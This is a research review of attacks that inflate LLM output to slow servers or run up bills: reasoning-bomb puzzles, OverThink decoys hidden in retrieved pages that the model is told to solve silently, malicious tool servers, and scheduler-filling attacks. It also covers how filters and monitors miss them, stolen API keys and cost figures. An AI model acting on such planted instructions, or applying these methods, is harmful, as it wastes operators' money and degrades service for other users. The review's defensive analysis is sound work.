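| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 11,926 | 18,136 | 9,591 | 2,222 |
| Puzzles from an untrained attacker model | 13,904 | 15,721 | 20,465 | 6,400 |
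| ReasoningBomb, up to 256 tokens | 18,759 | 21,538 | 24,701 | 6,783 |

The size of the effect depends heavily on which ordinary prompts the attack is compared with. ReasoningBomb produced 16 times as many tokens as short factual questions, but only 1.6 times as many as competition mathematics. The paper's summary figure of six to seven times as many as "benign queries" matches the average of the two easier sets. A customer who uses a reasoning model for mathematics already sends requests that take nearly as much computation as the attack.

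The untrained attacker model, simply told to write puzzles of this kind, elicited about three-quarters as many tokens on average as the trained one, and almost as many on GPT-5. The results for commercial models also come from small samples. To limit the load on live services, the researchers sent them only a tenth of most prompt sets, which left 15 attack puzzles and three competition problems per model, each run three times.

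Liu and colleagues measure amplification as generated tokens divided by prompt tokens, by analogy with reflection attacks. Their shortest puzzles, about 60 tokens each, had a ratio of 287. The ratio was 104 for the 256-token version and 47 for a 512-token version. Competition mathematics had a ratio of 97.

Their results do not support their conclusion that the shortest workable prompt does the provider the most harm. The version with a ratio of 287 generated the fewest tokens of the three, 17,096 on average. The ratio matters in a reflection attack because the attacker has to pay for the bandwidth that carries the queries. A subscriber with a fixed number of messages has no such reason to save prompt tokens, and does the most damage with the puzzle that produces the longest output.

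### Searching with nothing but the length of the reply

ThinkTrap, the attack by Li and colleagues, measures the length of real replies instead of predicting it. It sends 20-token prompts to the target, counts the tokens in the replies and uses the counts to choose the next batch. The search works on lists of numbers and converts them to text using a table from an open model that represents each token as such a list. The researchers tested the attack in mid-2025 on eight models, from Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters to Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each model, the search found a prompt that produced at least 4,096 tokens, using a budget of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. The researchers estimated that a search cost about 2 cents on DeepSeek-R1 and 44 cents on an OpenAI model.

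The 4,096 tokens were also the maximum the researchers allowed in these tests. Reaching that limit is a modest result for a reasoning model, since DeepSeek-R1 averaged 6,407 tokens on everyday questions in Liu and colleagues' tests. It is more notable for Llama 3.2, which has no reasoning phase and would normally give a much shorter answer.

ThinkTrap's prompts also transfer poorly. Prompts that worked on one eight-billion-parameter model mostly produced fewer than 800 tokens on others, even on larger models from the same Llama family. They transferred much better to models fine-tuned on the same DeepSeek-R1 reasoning examples. Li and colleagues infer that the weakness comes from the fine-tuning rather than the underlying model. If so, updating the model may well stop a prompt from working, although the attacker can repeat the search cheaply.

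*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares two automated attacks that also use only the model's replies, though they require knowledge of how the model divides text into tokens. One evolves prompts of three to seven English words. The other uses reinforcement learning to write openings of up to 64 tokens. Each output's score is its length divided by the size of the model's context window, so an output that scores 1 would fill the window by itself.

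The reinforcement-learning attacker raised the average score of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 0.66 to 2.70. In 46% of trials, the model was still generating text when it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens, compared with 2.3% without the attack. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model was much more resistant. Its score rose from 0.09 to 0.50, and it never reached the limit.

The evolved prompts did worse. On DeepSeek-Coder they scored 0.49, while random English words scored 0.50. That model is a base model, meaning its developers haven't trained it to answer a question and then stop, so it tends to ramble after almost any short input. All five models in the study were small and several years old. The study shows that some small models have trouble stopping, but it provides little evidence about the large models that companies sell through APIs.

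### Attacks that need no account with the victim

In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hide a decoy problem in content that an application is likely to retrieve, such as a web page or a code repository. When a user asks an unrelated question, the application gives the model both the question and the poisoned content. The planted text also gives the model a reason to solve the decoy and leave it out of the reply. The user gets a correct answer and may notice only a longer wait, while the application's owner usually pays for the extra tokens.

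Sudoku puzzles make better decoys than problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, even though people find the Olympiad problems harder. Averaged over three models, the puzzles took 21,080 reasoning tokens and the Olympiad problems took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models reason longest on tasks with many small steps they can check, because each failed check sends them back to try another path.

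On a set of factual questions, the attack raised the average number of reasoning tokens used by o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, from about 920 to 13,500, and the answers stayed correct. In larger tests, the increase reached 46 times on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and about 12 times on stories that require several steps of inference. It reached 17 times when the decoy was in files that a coding agent read. The SQuAD increase was so large partly because finding a fact in a passage normally takes little reasoning.

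Kumar and colleagues also ran ReasoningBomb against o1 and measured an increase of only 1.12 times. Liu and colleagues ran OverThink against their ten models and got 7,928 tokens on average, less than half of what ReasoningBomb produced. The two teams were testing different situations. A ReasoningBomb puzzle is meant to be the user's whole request, so it probably works less well inside a document next to another question. OverThink needs a long poisoned document, so it scores lower when the measure is output per prompt token. Even in Liu and colleagues' tests, OverThink got more tokens out of GPT-5 (11,301) than any version of ReasoningBomb did.

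*CODE* (2026) describes a related attack that poisons the document collection an application searches, using contradictions to prolong the reasoning.

An attacker can make a model write more through an agent than through a single call, because one agent task can involve many calls to the model. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built malicious versions of tool servers, the programs that carry out an agent's tool calls. The malicious server withholds the result and tells the agent to make more tool calls first, each containing a long stretch of filler. After several rounds, it returns the real result and the agent finishes its task. If the model can write at most M tokens per call, an attack spread over n calls can make it write up to n × M tokens.

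Under attack, six models generated an average of between 57,000 and 90,000 tokens per query, with each call limited to 16,384. In 76% to 96% of queries, the agent both took the long route and completed the task correctly. Mistral Large had the largest increase, 658 times, from an average of 87 tokens to 57,255. The smallest increase was 66 times, for a model that used 1,298 tokens normally and 85,037 under attack. That ratio was ten times smaller, even though the attack added more tokens, because the model normally used more.

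These figures include only output. Agents usually resend the conversation with each call, so the model also has to read the filler from earlier calls as input. If each of six calls adds 12,000 tokens, the model writes 72,000 tokens and also reads 12,000 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 180,000 tokens of old filler. Providers can reduce this work by keeping the KV cache between calls.

The attacker must get a developer to connect the malicious server, or take over one already in use. Zhou and colleagues worked in a simulator, with tasks that needed only one tool. An agent that can choose among several tools might stop using a slow one, or might be delayed even longer if several were malicious.

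### How well the results apply to current models

Zhou and colleagues tested no closed commercial model through its API. The newest commercial models in the other experiments, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, came out in the second half of 2025. Their makers have since released successors, so the exact token counts are out of date. The cause of the high counts remains, since developers still let models decide how long to reason and agents still act on text from outside sources.

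Newer models could be more or less vulnerable. GPT-5 used 2,222 tokens on competition problems for which DeepSeek-R1 used 18,136, which suggests that developers can make models reason with far fewer tokens. But Kumar and colleagues report that newer generations of models use up to 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens. They also note that the price of output rose from $1.50 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 to $270 for GPT-5.5 Pro. That comparison is between a cheap early model and a premium recent one, so it overstates how much a typical customer's costs have risen.

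Liu and colleagues capped output at 32,768 tokens for open models and 64,000 for commercial ones, which affected some of the results. Nemotron, an open model, averaged 32,530 tokens on the shortest puzzles, so it might have written much more with a higher limit. A lower limit would have made the attack look weaker. An operator who allows only 4,000 tokens would avoid most of the increases in the table, but would also cut off many answers to legitimate hard questions.

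None of the teams ran a sustained attack on a commercial service. They show that a few words can produce very long output, but whether this slows service for other customers depends on how the provider shares its machines among them. Liu et al. and Li et al. studied that question separately, on their own servers.

### Can a filter recognise a costly prompt?

The simplest input filter measures perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model:

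perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

Gibberish has high perplexity, so a perplexity filter works against attacks like Engorgio. Liu and colleagues combined it with a second check, in which GPT-4o judged whether a prompt was designed to waste computation. Together the two checks flagged every Engorgio and AutoDoS prompt, but only 10% of OverThink prompts and 0.2% of ReasoningBomb prompts, which are readable puzzles.

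A stricter perplexity limit would not have helped against the malicious tools. Zhou and colleagues set their limit at the highest perplexity they found in genuine tool descriptions, which was between 39 and 94 depending on the model used to measure it. The attack text averaged only 11 to 15, so a stricter limit would reject genuine descriptions well before it rejected the attack.

Output monitors can check a reply as the model writes it. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-4o read only the first 2,000 tokens of each reply, because by the end the model would already have done the work. Adding this monitor to the input checks raised detection of ReasoningBomb to 1.6%. The combined system could barely distinguish the attack from legitimate math problems, since it also flagged 1.1% of replies to the competition problems, which is consistent with one false alarm in 90 replies.

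This is limited evidence against filters in general. The researchers tested detection on only one target model, and their judge was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They also instructed it to treat puzzles and complex reasoning as normal, which makes an attack in the form of a puzzle hard to catch. A newer judge given examples of the attack might do better, but it would have to read every request, which would add to the provider's costs.

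Li and colleagues tried a monitor that needs less compute and stops a reply when the same four-token sequences recur too often. Their server still collapsed after several tens of ThinkTrap prompts, because the replies repeated the same ideas in different words. The monitor also slowed the server before the attack took effect, since it had to inspect every reply.

Safety classifiers did no better against malicious tools. Zhou and colleagues gave complete records of the agents' work to two models that companies use to detect harmful content, and also asked the agents' own models to watch for suspicious behaviour. Each method caught fewer than 3% of the attacks. The content was harmless, and the extra calls looked like a normal part of using the tool. Gu and colleagues similarly note that monitors that check only the quality of the answer can miss an attack that leaves the answer unchanged.

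If attacks are rare, even a much better filter would flag more honest requests than attacks. Suppose one request in a thousand is an attack, and a filter catches 90% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of honest requests. Out of 100,000 requests, it would catch 90 attacks and flag 999 honest ones. A provider that blocked every flagged request would mostly turn away paying customers with hard questions.

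Decoys in retrieved content should be easier to spot, because there is little reason for a web page to contain a puzzle for an AI model to solve. Kumar and colleagues found that targeted filters could catch their general-purpose decoys. But they also designed decoys for particular pages, which make the facts a reader needs seem to depend on solving the puzzle. Filtering out such a decoy may also remove those facts.

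Zhou and colleagues suggest that operators compare an agent's behaviour with its normal use of each tool. They haven't built such a monitor, but their results show what it could look for. A task that normally takes 87 tokens would stand out at 57,000, even if each message looked harmless.

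## Do one user's expensive requests slow down everyone else?

One user's long requests slow other users down when they use up a resource the whole server needs, usually accelerator memory. While memory is free, a modern server can work on a very long answer alongside many short ones, and other users barely notice. Researchers disagree about how easily an attacker can use up that memory, partly because they tested servers that divide hardware among users in different ways.

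### How a server shares its accelerators

With static batching, a server runs a group of requests together and starts the next group only when the longest answer has finished. One 30,000-token answer then holds up everyone waiting behind it.

Continuous batching removes this dependence. The server works in short steps, each of which normally adds one token to every running answer. When an answer ends, the scheduler can fill its place at the next step, so a short request can start and finish while a long answer is still running. A long prompt could still stall the other requests during its prefill, so many servers split the prefill over several steps. *Scheduling in inference engines* quotes code comments that describe how vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, does this. At each step, the scheduler assigns every request a number of tokens: one if it is generating, up to the whole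 prompt if it is new, or something in between if the prompt is split.

*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes vLLM's default rules. Requests start in a waiting queue, and the scheduler moves them to a running queue in order of arrival. The server divides KV cache memory into blocks and gives each running request more blocks as its text grows. A request keeps its blocks until it finishes or the scheduler evicts it, whereas the scheduler constantly reassigns places in the current step.

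Two measurements show how other users are affected. Time to first token covers the wait in the queue and the prefill. Time per output token measures how quickly the rest of the answer is generated.

### A server that handles one request at a time

In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, 10% malicious traffic took up 64.3% of the compute time and roughly halved the number of honest requests served. The simulated server ran requests one at a time in order of arrival, without batching, and each request occupied all eight of its A100 accelerators. The honest traffic was 100 short factual questions, and the attack traffic came from ten ReasoningBomb puzzles. The researchers replaced up to a tenth of the honest requests with puzzles and tested four limits on response length.

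The compute share reveals how much each attack request cost. If a fraction p of requests is malicious and each costs c times as much as an honest one, the attacker's share of compute time is

s = pc / (pc + 1 − p), so c = s(1 − p) / (p(1 − s))

With p = 0.1 and s = 0.643, c is 0.5787 / 0.0357, or about 16. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for the other limits.

| Response limit (tokens) | Honest requests per minute, no attack | Honest requests per minute, 10% malicious | Attacker's share of compute time | Implied cost of an attack request |
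|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 9.65 | 6.90 | 27.4% | 3.4 times |
| 8,192 | 8.69 | 5.73 | 43.0% | 6.8 times |
| 16,384 | 7.89 | 4.36 | 57.2% | 12 times |
| 32,768 | 8.52 | 4.28 | 64.3% | 16 times |

An attack request could plausibly take 16 times as long as an honest one, since the puzzles also produced about 16 times as many tokens as short factual questions in the team's earlier tests. The fall in throughput, however, suggests a lower ratio. At the highest limit, an honest request took about 7.0 seconds without an attack. If that had stayed the same during the attack, a drop to 4.28 requests per minute would mean that an attack request took only about nine times as long. The estimates differ because the honest requests in the mixed run were faster, at about 5.0 seconds each. With so few prompts, chance differences like this one affect the result.

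Part of the drop also comes from the experiment's design, because replacing a tenth of the honest requests would cut honest throughput by 10% even if the puzzles took no more computation than the questions they replaced. The attacker's share would be much smaller if the honest traffic consisted of competition mathematics problems instead of short factual questions.

### How far batching protects other users

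Wang and colleagues argue that continuous batching makes most long-output attacks "self-inflicted rather than contagious". They ran Qwen3-8B under vLLM on one GPU with batches of 16 and tested it with LoopLLM, an attack that gets a model to repeat itself. Even when LoopLLM requests made up 50% to 75% of the traffic, honest users waited only about 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token.

Their explanation is that a long answer holds one of the B places in the batch while the other B − 1 keep turning over. On average, an attacking request therefore adds at most this much to another user's time to first token:

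extra wait ≤ prefill time of the attacking request / B

With 16 places and a prefill of 100 milliseconds, the limit is about 6 milliseconds, however long the answer is. The formula assumes that the server has free memory and isn't nearly full, and it covers only one attacking request. If an attacker filled all 16 places with long answers, the next user would have to wait for one to end.

Batching protects other users from a longer initial wait better than it protects them from slower output. At each step, the accelerator reads the KV cache of every running request, so a long answer makes each step slightly longer for everyone. In this test, the time per output token rose by about 5 milliseconds, or 7%.

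Commercial services batch requests, so Wang and colleagues' experiment resembles them more closely than Liu and colleagues' simulation does. The simulation shows how much computation an attacker can use, but its result, a halving of throughput, is a poor prediction for a server that batches requests and has spare capacity.

### When the memory runs out

How soon the room runs out depends on how much KV cache each token needs:

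bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

For each token, the model stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, in every layer for each KV head. A KV head is a part of the attention mechanism with its own keys and values, and the head dimension is the length of each list. A large model with 80 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB, per token, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A request with 32,768 tokens holds 10 GiB by the time it finishes.

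Suppose a server has 400 GiB left for the KV cache after loading the model. It can hold about 2,200 requests of 600 tokens each, but only 40 requests of 32,768 tokens each. Long requests also keep their memory for longer. Ignoring the prompt, a request that generates G tokens at a steady pace holds an average of G/2 tokens in the cache, for a time proportional to G. Its memory use multiplied by time therefore grows with G². By this measure, a 30,000-token answer uses 10,000 times as much as a 300-token answer, although it is only 100 times as long.

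When vLLM runs short of blocks, it stops admitting requests. If the first request in the queue doesn't fit, smaller requests behind it wait even if there is room for them, which is known as head-of-line blocking. The running answers keep growing, and when one needs a block and none is free, the scheduler preempts the most recently admitted request. Current versions discard that request's KV cache, return the request to the front of the queue and later recompute the prompt and all the text generated so far. Older versions could instead copy the cache to the machine's main memory and back. Preempting the newest request can favour an attacker whose long answer started early, because the newest request may well be someone else's short question.

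The table shows how long honest users waited at this stage in the main experiments by Wang and colleagues. It gives the average time to first token, in seconds, for three models on vLLM. ExtendAttack is another published long-output attack, which makes a model decode disguised text step by step. Fill and Squeeze is the researchers' own attack on the scheduler.

| | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
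|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 | 3.46 | 1.07 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 10.55 | 13.29 |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain prompts | 11.05 | 97.83 | 5.31 |
| Fill and Squeeze, ExtendAttack prompts | 35.95 | 104.50 | 16.08 |

ExtendAttack made honest users of the DeepSeek model wait more than 13 seconds, without using any information about the scheduler. During the same attack on Gemma, the server preempted requests 3,179 times, compared with none in normal use. These numbers don't fit the claim that long-output attacks mostly hurt the attacker. Batching isolated users from long outputs only until the outputs filled the memory.

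Li and colleagues filled the memory of a much weaker server, which ran an eight-billion-parameter model on four older consumer GPUs. They sent it ten ThinkTrap prompts a minute. Each prompt took about four minutes to process, so roughly 40 were running at once by the time the first one finished. After 80 prompts, memory use on the busiest GPU had risen from less than 4 GB to 8 GB, and many requests failed or timed out.

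Limiting answers to 1,024 tokens hardly helped, and even a limit of 256 didn't prevent a slowdown. Ten 256-token answers a minute come to only 43 tokens per second, and the single GPU in the experiments by Wang and colleagues generated about 29 tokens per second for each user. A slowdown on a server that struggles with 43 tokens per second in total is weak evidence of how a commercial service would perform. The model also ran on Transformers, a general-purpose library, rather than on a program built to serve many users.

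Gu and colleagues point out in their survey that the amount of extra work an attack causes doesn't alone determine whether a system fails. Spare capacity, existing limits, and whether unfinished work piles up also matter.

### Attacks aimed at the scheduler

In a Fill and Squeeze attack, the attacker first sends requests that produce long answers until the server's KV cache is nearly full. Shorter requests then repeatedly push the cache past its limit, and each time the scheduler has to preempt a request. A few extra tokens from the attacker can force the server to recompute thousands of tokens of another user's text.

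The attacker can't see how full the memory is, but can estimate it from the timing of streamed tokens. Every step slows down as the combined KV cache grows, so the attacker's own answers arrive more slowly when other users add to the load. The researchers trained a small model to make this estimate, using their own server with the same type of GPU and the same language model as the target.

Both stages were necessary. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, the full attack raised the average time to first token to 12.1 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for long requests alone. Short requests alone caused no preemptions. At the token prices the researchers assumed, each run in the main experiments cost the attacker less than a dollar.

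The delays behind these averages were very uneven. On Qwen3-8B with plain prompts, the slowest 1% of honest requests waited about 400 seconds or more, and those waits account for over a third of the 11-second average. Most users waited far less than the average, and a few probably gave up.

Fill and Squeeze doesn't always beat a simpler attack. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack alone caused longer waits than Fill and Squeeze with plain prompts. On SGLang, another serving program, ordinary long-output attacks did slightly better than Fill and Squeeze on two of three models. On Gemma, LoopLLM raised the wait to 267 seconds and Fill and Squeeze raised it to 212. SGLang reserves memory for up to 4,096 future tokens per request, so requests that may produce long answers can block the queue before the memory is full.

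The attack stopped working when the researchers spread the model over all eight GPUs of their server and kept the attack at the same strength. It also failed against Llama 3.1 8B, which they ran with a maximum context of 8,192 tokens and which tended to end its answers early. Busy periods help the attacker because honest users have already filled part of the memory. In tests that imitated recorded traffic, this cut the cost of the attack by about 40%.

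Wang and colleagues worked with an industry partner to passively observe a production deployment of a 235-billion-parameter model on two separate copies of the server, but they did not attack it. At the busiest stage, KV cache use ranged from 3% to 63%, so more than a third of the cache was free even at peak. Their timing method identified the level of memory use correctly 68% of the time, compared with 87% on the laboratory server. The timing signal is therefore present in production, but an attacker would still have to fill the remaining memory, and nobody has shown how much traffic that would take on a large service.

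### Flaws in the serving software

Some requests do far more damage than their length suggests because the serving software fails to limit them or handle them properly. Three vLLM advisories published in 2026 describe different versions of this problem.

A client can ask for several alternative answers to the same prompt by setting a parameter called n. vLLM versions before 0.19.0 didn't limit n. According to GCVE's *GHSA-3MWP-WVH9-7528* (2026), one request with an enormous value made the server create millions of copies of the request and run out of memory before anything reached the scheduler. The attacker didn't need to log in, although a provider that checks API keys before passing requests to vLLM would block anyone without a valid one. NixOS, a Linux distribution that tracks security flaws in its software, lists 0.19.0 as the fixed version.

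vLLM 0.19.0 limits n, the number of alternative answers a request can ask for, but permitted values could still cause long delays for other users. VulDB's *vllm-project vllm 0.19.0 Denial of Service* (2026) describes a valid request that asked for a moderate number of answers and for the probabilities of many candidate tokens at each step. In the reporter's test on one H100 GPU, this request raised another user's time to first token from about 13 milliseconds to about 18 seconds. The server didn't crash and kept working on that request.

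According to *CVE-2026-9540*, an analysis by the security company Miggo, the scheduler had not accounted for how much work these options require. The proposed fix limits the amount of this work in each batch and holds back new requests that would exceed the limit. OSV's vulnerability record, also titled *CVE-2026-9540* (2026) and last updated in July, described the fix as awaiting acceptance.

The third flaw let a specially made one-pixel image crash the engine when it was running an Idefics3-type vision model, according to OSV's *GHSA-grg2-63fw-f2qr* (2026). The software misread the image's dimensions, and the resulting error stopped the whole engine rather than just one request. The advisory links to a patch and includes code that catches the error and rejects the image.

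Limiting one parameter doesn't rule out similar flaws elsewhere. NixOS also lists a flaw, fixed in version 0.26.0, that let a client send unlimited prompts in one request. Each prompt took its own place in the engine, but a rate limit on requests would count them as one.

### Sharing by tokens served

Under first-come, first-served scheduling, a customer who sends more work gets more of the server's capacity. In 2024, Ying Sheng and colleagues proposed an alternative called the Virtual Token Counter (VTC). The scheduler keeps a running total of the tokens it has processed for each customer, usually giving output tokens more weight. When the server has room, the scheduler admits a request from the waiting customer with the lowest total. VTC adapts a method that networks and operating systems have long used to share capacity, according to *Equinox* (2025), a later paper on scheduling.

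VTC guarantees that two customers who both always have requests waiting receive nearly equal service over time. If one gets ahead, the scheduler admits the other's requests until the totals are close again. The maximum gap depends on the size of the requests and how much work fits in a batch. VTC doesn't guarantee speed, so waits can grow as more customers join and each one's share shrinks.

Suppose nine honest customers and one attacker always have requests waiting. If every account has equal weight, the attacker gets about 10% of the tokens, however long the answers are. If the attacker opens ten accounts, they get 10/19 of the tokens, or 53%. The protection therefore depends on how well the provider can recognise accounts that belong to the same person.

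Li and colleagues tested a scheduler modelled on VTC, using a 70-billion-parameter model on eight Ascend processors. The scheduler interrupted each request after a fixed number of tokens, such as 1,024, and moved it behind the others. The server then withstood ThinkTrap prompts from a single user, but long answers to legitimate users were also interrupted often, and several attackers at once could still congest the queue. Li and colleagues write in one place that the scheduler paused requests and in another that it terminated them. If it terminated them, much of the protection came from a cap on output length rather than from fair sharing.

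Equal numbers of tokens can also require very different amounts of hardware resources, which is the main objection to VTC in *Equinox*. By the memory arithmetic above, one 30,000-token answer uses 100 times as much memory-time as a hundred 300-token answers, but VTC would count the same output for both customers. *Equinox* therefore keeps two counters for each customer, one for the service the customer experiences and one for the resources the requests use. Its scheduler relies on predictions, and prompts designed to produce unexpectedly long answers would probably be among the hardest to predict.

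Limiting memory addresses the problem more directly. Wang and colleagues suggest capping the share of the KV cache that any one customer can hold. They also consider letting small requests pass a large one that doesn't fit, which would remove most head-of-line blocking, and preempting the request that holds the most memory instead of the newest one. Preempting the largest request would make an attacker's long answers the most likely to be interrupted, but it would also interrupt honest customers working with long documents.

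## Who pays when an attacker runs up tokens?

A request that ties up an accelerator also costs somebody money, and who pays depends on the payment arrangement. An attacker with an ordinary pay-per-token account pays for the attack. If the same prompts go through a free account or a flat subscription, the provider pays. If they go through a public chatbot, its developer pays, and if the attacker uses a stolen key, the key's owner is billed.

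### Free accounts, subscriptions and public chatbots

Liu and colleagues designed ReasoningBomb for use against flat-rate plans. They cite a remark by Sam Altman that users' politeness towards ChatGPT had cost OpenAI "tens of millions of dollars", none of which those users paid. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and each hostile message makes the model generate 20,500 tokens. At a list price of $40 per million output tokens, 25 such messages cost more than the monthly fee. The provider's own costs are presumably lower than the list price, so it would start losing money somewhat later.

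Free access also attracts people who want inference without paying for it. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 513 open-source projects that turn free web chats and coding tools into unofficial APIs. The projects draw on 64 services, and 93% of the repositories date from 2026, although some older ones may have disappeared. About a fifth of the 1,588 routes they traced can choose or switch between accounts, so an operator with several accounts can use several free allowances. Of the 62 services whose terms they could examine, 58 explicitly prohibit at least one of the practices involved. Hou and colleagues counted projects rather than requests, so their data don't show how much the providers lost.

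When an attacker runs up tokens through a public chatbot, the company that runs the chatbot pays. Vercel's *Protecting against token theft* describes Chipotlai Max, a coding agent that gets its answers from the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle. An adapter makes the chatbot look like an ordinary model API, so programmers can use it for work unrelated to customer support.

Vercel, a web-hosting company, had a similar problem with the AI chat in its documentation. On 12 April 2026, traffic rose to about ten times the normal volume and peaked at 1,300 requests a minute. Vercel estimates that a full day at that rate would have cost over $10,000, or about 0.53 cents per request. The actual loss was smaller because the bots sent only hundreds of thousands of requests over two days, and Vercel's bot filter blocked many of them. Even if all of them had reached the model, they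 would have cost at most about $5,300.

Vercel, which sells that filter, says AI requests are a million times as expensive as ordinary web requests, assuming that one prompt to an agent can cost $2. But in its own case, the April attack, the requests cost about 2,700 times as much as ordinary ones.

### What a day of requests costs

For an account that pays by the token, the bill is

bill = N × (p_in·L_in + p_out·(L_reasoning + L_out))

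N is the number of requests, and p_in and p_out are the prices of one input token and one output token. The three lengths are the same as in the earlier formula for the provider's cost.

Take a modest rate of ten requests a minute, or 14,400 a day, each with a 1,000-token prompt. An ordinary request leads to 500 reasoning tokens and a 500-token answer. A hostile one leads to an answer of the same length but 20,000 reasoning tokens, roughly what ReasoningBomb got out of the reasoning models of 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. One hostile request therefore costs

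$0.000008 × 1,000 + $0.00004 × 20,500 = $0.828

and a day of them costs 14,400 × $0.828, or $11,923. The table repeats the calculation with prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, assuming that every model uses the same number of tokens.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | One day of ordinary requests | One day of hostile requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $86 | $1,490 |
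| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $346 | $5,962 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $691 | $11,923 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $864 | $14,904 |

Someone typing into a chatbot can usually affect only the number of requests and tokens, but a thief with an API key can often also choose the model and its settings. For instance, Fable 5.2's fast mode costs twice as much as its normal mode, and using it would raise the bill for the hostile day to $23,846.

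Providers charge less for input that they have recently processed and stored. Reading stored input on Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal price. This discount barely affects the hostile requests above, because output accounts for 99% of their cost. It helps more with agents, which keep resending their history. The agent in the earlier example makes six calls and writes 12,000 tokens of filler in each. On Fable 5.2, the 72,000 output tokens cost $2.88, and rereading 180,000 tokens of old filler at the full input price costs another $1.44. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes. If the agent stores each piece of filler once and then rereads it at the discount, the $1.44 falls to about $0.62, which reduces the total bill by only about a fifth, from $4.32 to $3.50.

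With very long prompts, input can cost more than output. OpenAI doubles the input and cache prices of GPT-6 Astra for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens. A 270,000-token prompt costs $2.70 in input alone, and a 280,000-token prompt costs $5.60. Anthropic has no such surcharge on its recent models.

Tools can add fees that the formula leaves out. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the normal token price for the text a search returns. If each of the 14,400 ordinary requests led to five searches, the searches alone would cost $720, more than the tokens would cost on Fable 5.2. OpenAI also charges for the containers where a model runs code, up to $1.92 for 20 minutes.

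### Denial of wallet before language models

Attacks that run up a victim's bill are older than model APIs. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) covers them together with "economic denial of sustainability", another name for attacks that make a cloud service too expensive to run. The term "denial of wallet" comes from serverless computing, in which a cloud company runs a customer's code each time a request arrives and charges for the running time. *Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) defines the attack as "the intentional mass, and continual, invocation of serverless functions" that exhausts the victim's finances. Because the cloud platform adds capacity automatically, a flood of requests produces a large bill rather than an outage.

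Kelly and colleagues expected attackers to work slowly, using a "leech", a program that keeps calling the victim's functions at a rate too low to look suspicious. In their main example, a competitor sabotages a start-up by slowly inflating its apparent usage, then stopping after the start-up has borrowed and invested to serve its supposed new customers. The threat was theoretical, since nobody had publicly recorded a denial-of-wallet attack at the time.

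OWASP later applied the term to language models, where the price of a request depends mainly on tokens rather than running time. Attackers can also profit from the usage itself, because other people will pay for the text, code, images or video that a model API returns. That motive was mostly absent in serverless computing, where running someone else's function seldom produces anything worth selling.

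### How thieves get keys and sell access

In 2024 the security company Sysdig reported that attackers were using stolen cloud credentials to run language models, which it called LLMjacking. It estimated that a victim could lose about $46,000 a day in the worst case, where a thief used up the victim's quotas for a Claude 2 model in several regions. At current prices, sending 39 of the hostile Fable 5.2 requests described above every minute would cost about as much.

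Actual bills have since been much larger. Unit 42, the threat-research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which attackers found exposed credentials and used them within minutes. The charges came to nearly a million dollars before the victims discovered and contained the theft, though Unit 42 doesn't say how long that took.

Some thieves find keys in code repositories and badly secured file shares, while others use phishing or malware that collects passwords. More recently, attackers have planted malicious code in npm packages, which JavaScript programmers download and reuse. The code steals keys from the developer's machine, then infects the developer's own packages and spreads to the people who use them. A stolen developer account can be worse than a stolen key, because the thief can use it to create new keys, remove billing limits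 and turn off alerts.

Much of the stolen access goes to what Unit 42 calls transfer stations, grey-market services that sell model access at a fraction of the official price. Many advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. Customers buy credits and send their requests to the station, which forwards them using one of its stolen keys. Unit 42 traced large numbers of malicious requests to servers running new-api, an open-source program that handles this forwarding and billing. Some customers want to get around regional restrictions, and many are developers looking for lower prices.

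The thief earns much less than the victim loses. Vercel argues that reselling stolen inference at 5% to 10% of list price can still be very profitable, since the seller pays nothing for it. At 10%, the thief would earn $100,000 from $1 million of stolen usage.

### Google keys that opened Gemini

Thousands of website owners published working Gemini keys without making a mistake by the standards of the time. For more than a decade, Google told developers that keys for services such as Google Maps, which identified the project to bill, were not secrets and could go directly into a web page. The Gemini API accepted the same type of key when it launched. Once anyone enabled Gemini in a project, every unrestricted key in that project could use it, including Maps keys that had been public for years.

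*Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, by Joe Leon of Truffle Security, reports that a search of a November 2025 archive of the public web found 2,863 live keys that worked with Gemini. Truffle Security makes software for finding leaked keys. The keys' owners included financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. Some keys could also expose files their owners had stored through the Gemini API.

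Mobile apps contain such keys too. ThaiCERT's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Android Apps Expose Gemini AI Access* (2026) reports that the security firm Quokka found more than 35,000 Google keys in about 250,000 Android apps. Some of these keys may not open Gemini, because a key works only if its project has Gemini enabled and the key's restrictions allow it.

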